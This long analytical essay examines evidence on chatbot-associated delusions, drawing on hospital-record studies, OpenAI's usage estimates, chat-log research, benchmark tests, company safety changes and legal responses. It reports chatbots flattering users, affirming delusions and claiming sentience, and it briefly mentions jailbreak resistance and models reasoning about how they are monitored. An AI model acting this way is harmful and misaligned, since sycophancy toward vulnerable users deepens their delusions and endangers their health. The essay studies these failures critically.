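The highest count is at least 18 times the lowest, although every row uses the same hospital notes and the same raters' judgements. A historian of delusions might reasonably use the count of 56, which includes everyone whose illness involved AI in some way. Someone trying to determine whether chatbots make healthy people psychotic would use the last row.

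The last two rows are easy to mix up. A first episode doesn't show that a chatbot started the illness, because a person can have symptoms for weeks before anyone diagnoses a first episode, and a chatbot that makes those symptoms worse is an amplifier. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 61% were having their first episode, but the results suggest that most of these patients were already becoming ill.

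Only 29% of the patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use were in a first episode. Julia Sheffield, who worked on the study, thinks people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because their experiences are confusing and they are "hungry for answers". That is plausible, but doctors may also take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for years, and so learn more about the new patient's chatbot use.

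Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The timing is consistent with sycophancy making psychosis worse, but on its own it is weak evidence against GPT-4o. The period after the release was longer than the period before it, many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had heard more about the problem.

The study's 0.013% is a share of 215,712 mental health patients of every kind. Nobody knows how many of them used chatbots, so the figure is not the risk of becoming psychotic from using one. The study also covered only one medical centre, and its system for rating the chatbot's role has not been clinically validated.

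### A wider definition in Denmark

Østergaard's group had already searched the September 2022 to June 2025 records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, or 0.07%. That is more than five times the share at Vanderbilt.

Most of the gap comes from the definition. The Danish researchers counted a patient if a chatbot might have contributed to their symptoms in any way. Their examples included an anxious patient checking things compulsively, a patient with an eating disorder tracking calories, and someone asking about methods of suicide. Counting only the 11 of 38 patients whose main problem was delusions gives about 0.02%, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure given how small both numbers are.

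Another six patients were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Each of the remaining categories, including mania and depression, had fewer than five patients. A search for harm alone would have left out the 32 patients whose notes described using chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example for company or to understand their symptoms.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. The true number is probably higher, but the study gives no way to estimate by how much. He also says that the study does not document a direct causal relationship, and that part of the rise over time probably reflects staff becoming more aware of the technology.

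### Half a million users a week

The largest number comes from OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, cites the first percentage alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. Multiplying the two gives 560,000 people, a figure that Shah and Morrin also quote.

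OpenAI's 0.07% matches the Danish figure only by coincidence. The Danish researchers tried to judge whether a chatbot had harmed the patient. OpenAI counted users who might be psychotic or manic, whatever the reason. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT that his neighbours are stealing his thoughts would count, even if ChatGPT replied sensibly and he closed the app.

We would expect many such users in any group of 800 million people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites an estimate that 6% of people have a psychotic experience, such as a delusion or clinical hallucination, at some point in their lives. If ChatGPT's users are typical, that would be 48 million of them. So we can't tell from OpenAI's figure how much psychosis chatbots cause, if any.

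The counts also cover different periods. OpenAI counted people who showed signs in one week, while the Vanderbilt team looked for anyone affected over more than three years. Multiplying OpenAI's figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person might be counted in several weeks.

Finally, OpenAI relied on software to find these users, and it says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives. Suppose one user in 10,000 is psychotic or manic. If the software finds that person and wrongly flags six of the other 9,999, the estimate will be 0.07%, and six of the seven people flagged will have neither condition. OpenAI does not say how many of its flags were wrong. The software presumably missed people too, since someone with a delusion may refer to it only indirectly. The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

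OpenAI also estimated in the same post that about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, but each is roughly 1.2 million people, more than twice the number for psychosis and mania, the problem with the most alarming popular name.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts something related without using the word "psychosis", so anyone searching only for studies of "AI psychosis" could easily miss it. The paper looks for "disempowerment" in real conversations with AI, and one form of this is a distorted view of reality. It found severe potential for such distortion in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that distortion had occurred in 0.048%. These are shares of conversations, not of people, and a person can have a distorted view of reality without being ill.

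### Nineteen people's chat logs

Hospital notes rarely show what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the conversations themselves, 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some of them answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, the support group that Etienne Brisson founded.

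The researchers listed 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had an AI model check every message for them. The model flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and were sycophantic by the researchers' criteria in more than 70%.

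Moore and colleagues chose the term "AI delusions" over "AI psychosis" because it refers to a symptom rather than a diagnosis. The term suits their evidence, since a reader can recognise a delusional message in a chat log but cannot examine the person who wrote it.

The study doesn't measure how common such delusions are. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 people were cases by design. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users. Chatbots may well flatter everyone in most of their messages, and if so, flattery alone would not explain why these 19 people developed delusions.

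Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could keep people talking or could develop because they talk so much. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. Sycophancy and delusions appeared with both, but there was too little material to compare the two models.

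The study also gives some idea of how often automatic flags are wrong. Two of the researchers read every message that the AI model had marked as expressing violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. So 38% of the flags for violence were false, even among people whose conversations had gone badly wrong. OpenAI uses different software, but false alarms are likely to make up a larger share of the flags among ordinary users, because real cases are much rarer.

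Sarma and colleagues in San Francisco plan to work with Stanford University on a study comparing patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records. The study might show whether heavy use came before or after the symptoms, which neither hospital notes nor donated chat logs can reliably show.

### Testing chatbots with invented patients

Researchers can also test the chatbots directly, without patients. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 scripted conversations, each 12 turns long, in which an imaginary user gradually develops a delusion. The user begins lonely or curious, starts to see hidden connections, becomes convinced, and finally asks for help with something harmful. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the conversations and disguises them as harmless requests in the other half.

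They ran this test, called Psychosis-bench, on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Another model scored each reply 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for carrying on without confirming or denying it, and 2 for agreeing with it or building on it.

The average score was 0.91, which the paper describes as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions instead of challenging them. That slightly overstates the result, because the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.88. If every reply got a whole number, about 44% challenged the delusion, 35% endorsed it and the rest fell in between. That rate of endorsement is bad, but challenging the delusion was still the most common response.

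The models' scores varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26 and GPT-5 0.42, while GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested outside help in 4.6 of the six turns where the researchers looked for it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.7. Taken together, the models did worse when the user disguised the request.

A second test, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, used single messages. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the researchers sent 79 messages suggesting psychosis, and 79 ordinary ones of similar length, to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians then rated how appropriate the replies were. An early version of the paper, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, adds that the researchers ran the test on 28 and 29 August 2025 and the clinicians did not know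 which version had written each reply.

In a separate analysis of the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones. In the same research, analysing all three versions together gave a figure of 26 for the free version. The separate analyses gave 14 for GPT-4o and nine for GPT-5.

Odds are easy to misread as rates. If five in every 100 ordinary messages got a poor reply, the odds would be 5 to 95. Odds 43 times as high would mean poor replies to about 69 in every 100 psychotic messages, which is about 14 times as many, not 43. Psychiatric News writes that GPT-5 gave less appropriate replies at "nine times the rate", which confuses odds with rates.

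In both tests, the chatbots were especially weak on grandiosity, such as a user believing they have a special mission. In the *JAMA Psychiatry* test, messages showing grandiosity or disorganised communication got worse replies than messages showing other delusions. Disorganised communication rarely appears in press stories about "AI psychosis", so a researcher who based a test on those stories might have left it out.

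Neither test covers the models people use now. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time the second test appeared in March 2026. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a test, published in August, that follows models through long conversations as a user's psychosis develops. It includes delusions about AI itself, which an earlier test of five models had left out. Researchers will have to keep repeating such tests, because results from older models are of limited use to a doctor whose patient uses a newer one.

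Another approach is to measure users' language. *AI Psychosis* (2026) gives users a "DelusionScore" for how much delusion-related language they use, and finds that the score rises much less when the AI adjusts its replies based on it. This could make chatbots safer. But because the paper's title is the popular label, readers might take a rising score to mean that a person is becoming psychotic, even though people also use such language in fiction, religion and jokes.

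### What gets written down

The label affects these counts before researchers look at any records, because a doctor who has never heard of "AI psychosis" has little reason to ask patients about chatbots. In the survey by JMIR Publications, only a third of mental health professionals said they had met patients who used AI for their mental health. Yet Shah and Morrin cite a survey in which more than a third of UK adults had used a chatbot for that purpose. The surveys covered different countries and kinds of people, but many of the professionals probably had such patients without knowing it.

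This makes one of the Vanderbilt groups hard to interpret. It consists of 28 patients who had delusions about AI but whose notes did not record any chatbot use. Some may never have used a chatbot, since people can have delusions about a technology they have only heard of. Others may have used one regularly without a doctor asking about it. If all 28 had used chatbots and become worse as a result, the study's main count would double.

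The search words also affect the count. "ChatGPT" was the matching word for only 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases of AI psychosis, so a search for that word alone might have missed nearly half. The Danish team searched for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and 20 variant spellings generated with ChatGPT. Their search would still have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Copilot.

The count also depends on which illnesses a study includes. The Vanderbilt researchers kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, which is sensible for studying psychosis. If the Danish researchers had kept only patients with delusions, they would have excluded 27 of their 38 patients. The eating disorders and suicidal thoughts would have disappeared from the results, and a reader might have concluded that chatbots rarely contribute to either.

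The label can also inflate a count, because a doctor who has read about "AI psychosis" may record a psychotic patient's chatbot use as important when it was incidental. Clinicians' own tallies are especially prone to this error. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a forensic psychiatrist in California who found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people facing violent felony charges. That is about 7%, hundreds of times the Vanderbilt rate, but courts send forensic psychiatrists an unusual selection of people.

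One can argue, though, that without the label nobody would have counted any cases. The early version of the Vanderbilt paper begins with media concern about "AI psychosis" and the lack of systematic evidence. Moore and colleagues think giving people words for what happened to them can help more of them come forward.

The name probably brought more researchers to the subject, and sooner, but some would have studied it anyway. Psychiatric News reports that the Vanderbilt search began because clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Østergaard had been worried since 2023, before the label existed, and his group had already used the same method to study the effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The Danish records end on 12 June 2025, about two weeks before "ChatGPT psychosis" appeared in Futurism's headline, so staff were recording harm from chatbots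 before it had a popular name.

Publicity can reveal cases that doctors miss. In 2025 a Danish student developed mania and delusions during weeks of intense ChatGPT use, although neither he nor his relatives had a record of mental illness. He believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He told emergency department staff that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about this. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about delusions and chatbots, which said the newspaper had been unable to find a Danish case. He contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that, and then settled on a final diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

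## What the AI companies changed, and under which name

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, a problem it called "sycophancy". Futurism first used "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline two months later. Au Yeung and colleagues say that public discussion of "AI psychosis" led the industry to add safeguards. That discussion can't explain the April withdrawal, but it could explain some of the later changes.

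### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, became sycophantic. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with a set of "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so OpenAI thinks the new signal helped weaken the one that had kept sycophancy in check. Other changes may also have contributed, including one to how the model used its memory of past chats, although each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

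OpenAI's tests that could stop a release mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user, the danger people associate with jailbreaks. Such tests are poorly suited to catching a model that harms a friendly user by agreeing with them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but the formal test results were good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the model and later called that decision "the wrong call".

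The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to withdraw the release completely, which took about a day.

Users had complained loudly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting "outright delusions and destructive ideas", and says many people were calling the problem "AI sycophancy". Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. So people knew that the model could feed delusions, and OpenAI acted within days, even though the problem had no psychiatric name.

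The name "sycophancy" probably made it easier to agree on a fix, because it describes something the model does. Willison compared OpenAI's explanation to the report an engineer writes after an outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". An engineer who has introduced a bug can restore the previous version, but it is less obvious what an engineer should do about "psychosis", which describes the user's condition.

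OpenAI also quickly broadened what it meant by sycophancy. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described an excessively agreeable model and said the company would steer training away from flattery. By 2 May the company was also using the word for fuelling anger, reinforcing negative emotions and urging impulsive actions, and had linked it to mental health and "emotional over-reliance". So while "ChatGPT induced psychosis" was still barely more than the title of a Reddit thread, OpenAI had already raised most of the concerns it would later test for.

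OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if nobody could measure them precisely. It published sycophancy scores when it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

### From one fault to several kinds of conversation

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users were upset at losing a model they had become attached to, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

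OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. In the same statement, the company admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It had trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completions, which teaches a model to give a partial or general answer instead of refusing when a detailed answer could be dangerous.

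OpenAI next announced changes to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on 2 September that ChatGPT would start sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI also outlined 120 days of further work, including stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. In October it appointed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and it later offered grants for research on AI and mental health.

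In its post of 27 October, the source of the disputed 0.07% estimate, OpenAI sorted risky conversations into three categories: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. For each category, it wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing such conversations and how ChatGPT should respond. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI also made it more explicit in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that they should not affirm "ungrounded beliefs" that might relate to mental distress.

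OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fewer bad responses in real use (estimate) | Fewer bad responses than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable responses in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

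In the automated test for psychosis and mania, bad responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. The clinicians found a drop of only 39%. Part of the gap comes from the baseline, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI had also built the automated test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach the new model and to grade it, so a high score partly shows how well the model learned OpenAI's own rules.

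The clinicians are a better check, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The 39% figure seems the most believable estimate of the new model's improvement over GPT-4o on hard cases, and it is still large.

Progress after October was uneven. In December, OpenAI published mental health scores of 88.3% for GPT-5.1's instant version and 68.4% for its reasoning version. The equivalent scores for GPT-5.2 were 99.5% and 91.5%. The lower reasoning scores raise some doubt about the September plan, under which OpenAI had been sending people in distress to a reasoning model. They show that extra reasoning doesn't automatically make a model safer in this area, but not that the plan failed, because it named an earlier model than GPT-5.1.

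### Other companies' names for the same conduct

Anthropic has tended to name harms after what the model does. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it listed "the tendency to encourage delusional thinking" among the behaviours it had reduced, alongside sycophancy and deception. A company that uses this phrase has to test whether its model encourages delusions, but does not need to decide whether the user is ill. Anthropic puts its work on suicide and self-harm under the gentler heading of user wellbeing.

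Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere also wrote *Who's in Charge?*, the study of "disempowerment". The term covers users whose view of reality becomes distorted and users who hand over personal decisions or value judgements to the AI. It therefore includes a sane person who lets a chatbot write every message to their partner, whom a study of psychosis would miss. However, a doctor could not use a rate of disempowerment to estimate how many people need treatment.

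At Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman used "psychosis risk" mainly to refer to people believing that AIs are conscious, so he proposed building AIs that do not seem conscious. That would not do much for a user whose chatbot says plainly that it is a program but agrees with the user's delusion that the neighbours are spies.

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework for severe risks in September 2025, meaning the risk that someone could misuse a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. This definition leads to tests of how persuasive a model can be. Like "jailbreak", it involves a bad actor, whereas in most reported cases of AI-associated psychosis nobody was trying to manipulate anyone.

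Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, treated the problem as one of teenage safety. In late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, so it had to work out how old its users were. The policy does not protect 19-year-olds from a chatbot that feeds delusions, although psychotic illnesses often begin at about that age.

These differences make it hard to compare the companies using their own numbers, so outside tests are useful. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes one by the company Mpathic. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic ran them on six major models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score across safety and helpfulness. A separate test used signs of eating disorders, some disguised as talk of dieting, discipline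 or fitness. In general, the models handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases.

### What OpenAI scores

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with most major releases. The table compares the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the October post, with *GPT-5.6* (2026), published the following August. The August scores are for GPT-5.6 Sol. Percentages are the share of acceptable responses unless labeled otherwise.

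| Harm | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 52% hallucination rate on short factual questions | About 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Jailbreaks | 95.7% to 98.1%, depending on the type of request | A chart of how often the model withstands repeated attacks |
| Reinforcing delusions, under the name "mental health" | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6% | 96.1% |
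| Self-harm | 93.3% for intent, 89.0% for instructions | 90.1% |
| Sycophancy | No score | No score |

OpenAI changed its tests between the two cards, so the rows do not show whether its models improved. In 2025 it graded only the last response in a fixed conversation. By August 2026 it was using another model to play a difficult user, responding to what ChatGPT had just written, and grading every ChatGPT reply. The newer test much better imitates how delusions build up over a long exchange.

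The new scores can look more reassuring than they are because they are percentages of individual replies, and a conversation can contain many replies. If each reply had a 98.1% chance of being acceptable and failures were independent, the chance that all replies in a 50-reply conversation were acceptable would be $0.981^{50}$, or about 38%. About 62% of such conversations would therefore include at least one bad reply. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that percentage lower. OpenAI also deliberately chose hard cases, and warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use.

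GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score was significantly worse than the 96.7% scored by the model it replaced. OpenAI released Sol anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad responses in a trial with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. It had also released a model in April 2025 after a reassuring trial with users. The two decisions differ because this time OpenAI was looking for the specific harm and disclosed the bad result. But after the April 2025 release, the company had written that it should be critical of reassuring numbers when other evidence conflicts with them.

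OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and much stronger resistance to jailbreaks. Indirect prompt injections failed 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging in November that it had since seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

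The missing sycophancy scores are surprising, given that sycophancy was the fault OpenAI had to apologise for. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the result, and models do lose points on the mental health test for agreeing with a delusion. But if ChatGPT tells someone who is mentally well that their terrible business plan is brilliant, and they invest their savings in it, neither the mental health score nor the emotional reliance score is likely to reflect that.

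OpenAI has been more careful with some of its other names. Six days after publishing the Astra card, it revised a section on "metagaming", its word for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. The revised heading refers to "verbalized" metagaming, because the test detects only reasoning that the model writes out. But the name "mental health" is far broader than its test, which OpenAI created for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A reader who sees 98.1% for mental health could easily assume that the figure also covers depression and eating disorders.

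### Did "AI psychosis" cause any of this?

Au Yeung and colleagues support their claim about safeguards by citing OpenAI's October post. The post shows that OpenAI added safeguards after the label became popular, but it doesn't use the phrase "AI psychosis" or give public discussion as a reason. OpenAI had obvious motives to leave both out, so their absence is weak evidence, and the order of events is more informative.

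If the label "ChatGPT psychosis" influenced anything OpenAI did, it was most likely the statement of 4 August 2025. By then newspapers had been covering "ChatGPT psychosis" for weeks, and the parents of Adam Raine had not yet sued over his suicide. But the coverage described people who had been committed to hospital or killed, which would have alarmed a company whatever the press called the problem. OpenAI itself used the word "delusion". GPT-5 came out three days later, so most of the work on it must have started before the press settled on a name.

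A lawsuit better explains what happened next. OpenAI published its statement about safeguards weakening on the day the Raine family sued, and announced its 120-day plan a week later. Axios noted that OpenAI had already been working on the problem, so the suit may have affected the timing of the announcements more than their content. The lawsuits have continued to matter. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* covers new safety notifications and tests based on long simulated conversations, as well as the California court's decision to coordinate the cases against the company.

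OpenAI did at least as much about some harms with less famous names as it did about psychosis, which suggests that the label was not the main cause of its changes. Emotional reliance had no comparable label, but OpenAI gave it its own taxonomy and test at the same time, and estimated a larger improvement in real use than for psychosis. OpenAI did more about self-harm. It later added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time, but limited them to self-harm and harm to others, even though they seem ideal for detecting a delusion that grows over weeks of conversation. This may be because self-harm and violence are more often fatal, and because most of the prominent lawsuits are about suicide or violence.

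Eating disorders provide some evidence on the other side. They are dangerous, and the Danish hospital records suggest that chatbots sometimes make them worse, but the problem has no catchy name. OpenAI did not include them in its October 2025 categories. In August 2026 it published an eating disorder score for users under 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8%, its lowest result in the six teenage categories. Perhaps psychosis got attention earlier because so many people were talking about it. OpenAI's explanation was that psychosis and mania are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. Both explanations are reasonable, and we can't tell from outside which consideration came first.

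The fear of losing users mostly pushed OpenAI the other way. It released the sycophantic update partly because people in the trial liked it, and it brought GPT-4o back because customers missed it. Some users did complain about the flattery, but a company that followed only its users' ratings would probably still have ended up with a sycophantic model.

So the label may have changed what OpenAI worked on first, and it probably added to the pressure from the press, but there is little sign that any particular safeguard depended on it. When Character.AI restricted teenagers, it said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chats might affect them.

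### Whose trouble is it?

Critics suspect that AI companies choose names that place the problem in the user. "Psychosis", "self-harm" and "emotional reliance" all describe a person, and the October post describes symptoms of mental illness as "universally present in human societies". A reader could conclude that some people who use ChatGPT happen to be mentally ill, and that ChatGPT isn't the cause. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, discussed the same post under the title "About Chatbot Psychosis", which includes the chatbot in the name.

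The observation about mental illness is true, and the figures would have been misleading without it. The technology newsletter Platformer, writing about the post, also noted that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, then asked how far chatbots trigger or worsen such conditions. It also said the sycophancy of April had pushed users into "spirals of delusion".

The word "sycophancy" doesn't fit the critics' theory well. OpenAI put it in the titles of two posts, blamed its own training and testing, and did not suggest that users had been unusually vulnerable. Anthropic also blamed the model with its phrase about encouraging delusional thinking. Even OpenAI's mental health score measures the model's mistakes. If a psychotic man tells ChatGPT that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and ChatGPT gently disagrees and suggests that he talk to someone, the response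 counts as a success, however ill he is.

A company's choice of words seems to depend on its audience. When OpenAI explained a bad update to its customers, it called the fault sycophancy and accepted the blame. When it answered the Raine family in court, where accepting blame could be very expensive, it wrote about their son's "misuse". The system cards fall somewhere in between, because their headings describe the user while their scores rate the product.

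The headings have been moving further towards medicine. In August 2026 OpenAI reported its simulated mental health conversations under "Safety", along with hate and violent crime. A month later, in the Astra card, it moved them to "Health", next to a test of medical advice. The move may only be tidying, but it makes feeding a delusion look less like a defect and more like poor care. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) then extended the testing from emergencies to everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships, with help from more than 80 licensed experts. The wider test is worth having because far more people have such problems than have psychosis. But it would be a poor substitute for the narrower one, because a model could do well on average and still fail the few users who are losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published two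 weeks later, has separate sections for the two tests.

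## What lawmakers, regulators and courts call it, 2025 to 2026

On 9 December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" output. For about six months the press had been covering "AI psychosis", which sounds like an illness in the user. The attorneys general, who enforce state consumer protection law, described a fault in the product instead. In the copy of the letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), "AI psychosis" appears once, in the title of an article in a footnote.

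### The letter from the attorneys general

Many of the same officials had signed an August letter about children from the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), which followed a Reuters investigation of Meta's rules for its chatbots. The rules had also allowed "verifiably false" content, but the officials put that outside the scope of their letter. By December, false content was part of their main complaint.

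The December letter defines both of its key words. It defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Most of the examples in that definition come from OpenAI's post about its flattering GPT-4o update, which the letter cites. The officials thus used OpenAI's account of its own mistake to define a term they then used against the whole industry.

A "delusional output" is one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including output that makes the chatbot seem human. A delusion in the clinical sense is a belief that somebody holds, whereas this definition covers invented court cases and nearly every other AI hallucination. It arguably also covers a chatbot telling a customer it is happy to help. But a reply such as "tell me more about the men following you" contains no false statement, and whether it misleads depends on who is reading it.

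The harms in the letter are just as mixed. The officials list several deaths, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, as well as domestic violence, poisoning, hospital admissions for psychosis and "other delusional spirals". In the poisoning case, a man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and the bromide made him psychotic.

They also assert that these outputs have harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities", which is more than psychiatrists have been able to establish.

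The letter did not create any new law. The officials argued that the companies might be breaking existing laws, which require them to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. They added that some conversations might amount to crimes, such as encouraging a suicide, and that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026:

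- **Testing and outside checks:** write policies on sycophantic and delusional output and train the people who rate answers to follow them; test models before release and publish the results; report where models might show bias, sycophancy or delusions, and on what data; let outsiders audit models and publish their findings without permission.
- **After release:** have a working procedure for recalling a model; publish a log of incidents and how quickly the company responds; notify users who may have seen harmful output.
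- **Design:** keep a warning permanently on the screen where people type; reduce "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users.
- **Management:** separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue; make named executives responsible; protect employees who raise concerns and give users a way to complain.
- **Children and emergencies:** block output that encourages children towards drugs, violence, self-harm or secrecy from their parents; suit conversations to the user's age; publish rules on when to alert parents, professionals or the police.

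The officials demand recalls because they treat the harm as a product fault. They refer companies to the recall checklist of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with ordinary consumer goods. The request was practical, since OpenAI had in effect recalled a model in April 2025. If the officials had written about psychosis instead, they would first have had to argue that particular people were ill and that chatbots had caused the illness.

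Nine of the 16 demands mention sycophancy, delusions or both, and the loose definition of "delusional" could weaken them. A company asked to test for delusional output could publish its error rate on trivia questions. That would fit the definition but would not measure how the model responds to a user who thinks the neighbours are spies.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) does not list California among the letter's signatories. The letter gives California addresses for 11 of the 13 companies, but other states can still act against a company that serves their residents.

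### Laws about suicide and therapy

New York enacted its law on companion chatbots on 9 May 2025, seven weeks before Futurism put the popular label "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

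ChatGPT told Eugene Torres, an accountant, that he could fly. The reminder would probably have done little for him, because he presumably knew ChatGPT was a program and the danger came from what it told him. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it might not have applied to his conversations anyway.

Illinois treats a chatbot that offers therapy as an unlicensed therapist. *Public Act 104-0054*, which became law in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public and lets the state fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. They need a client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for AI to process.

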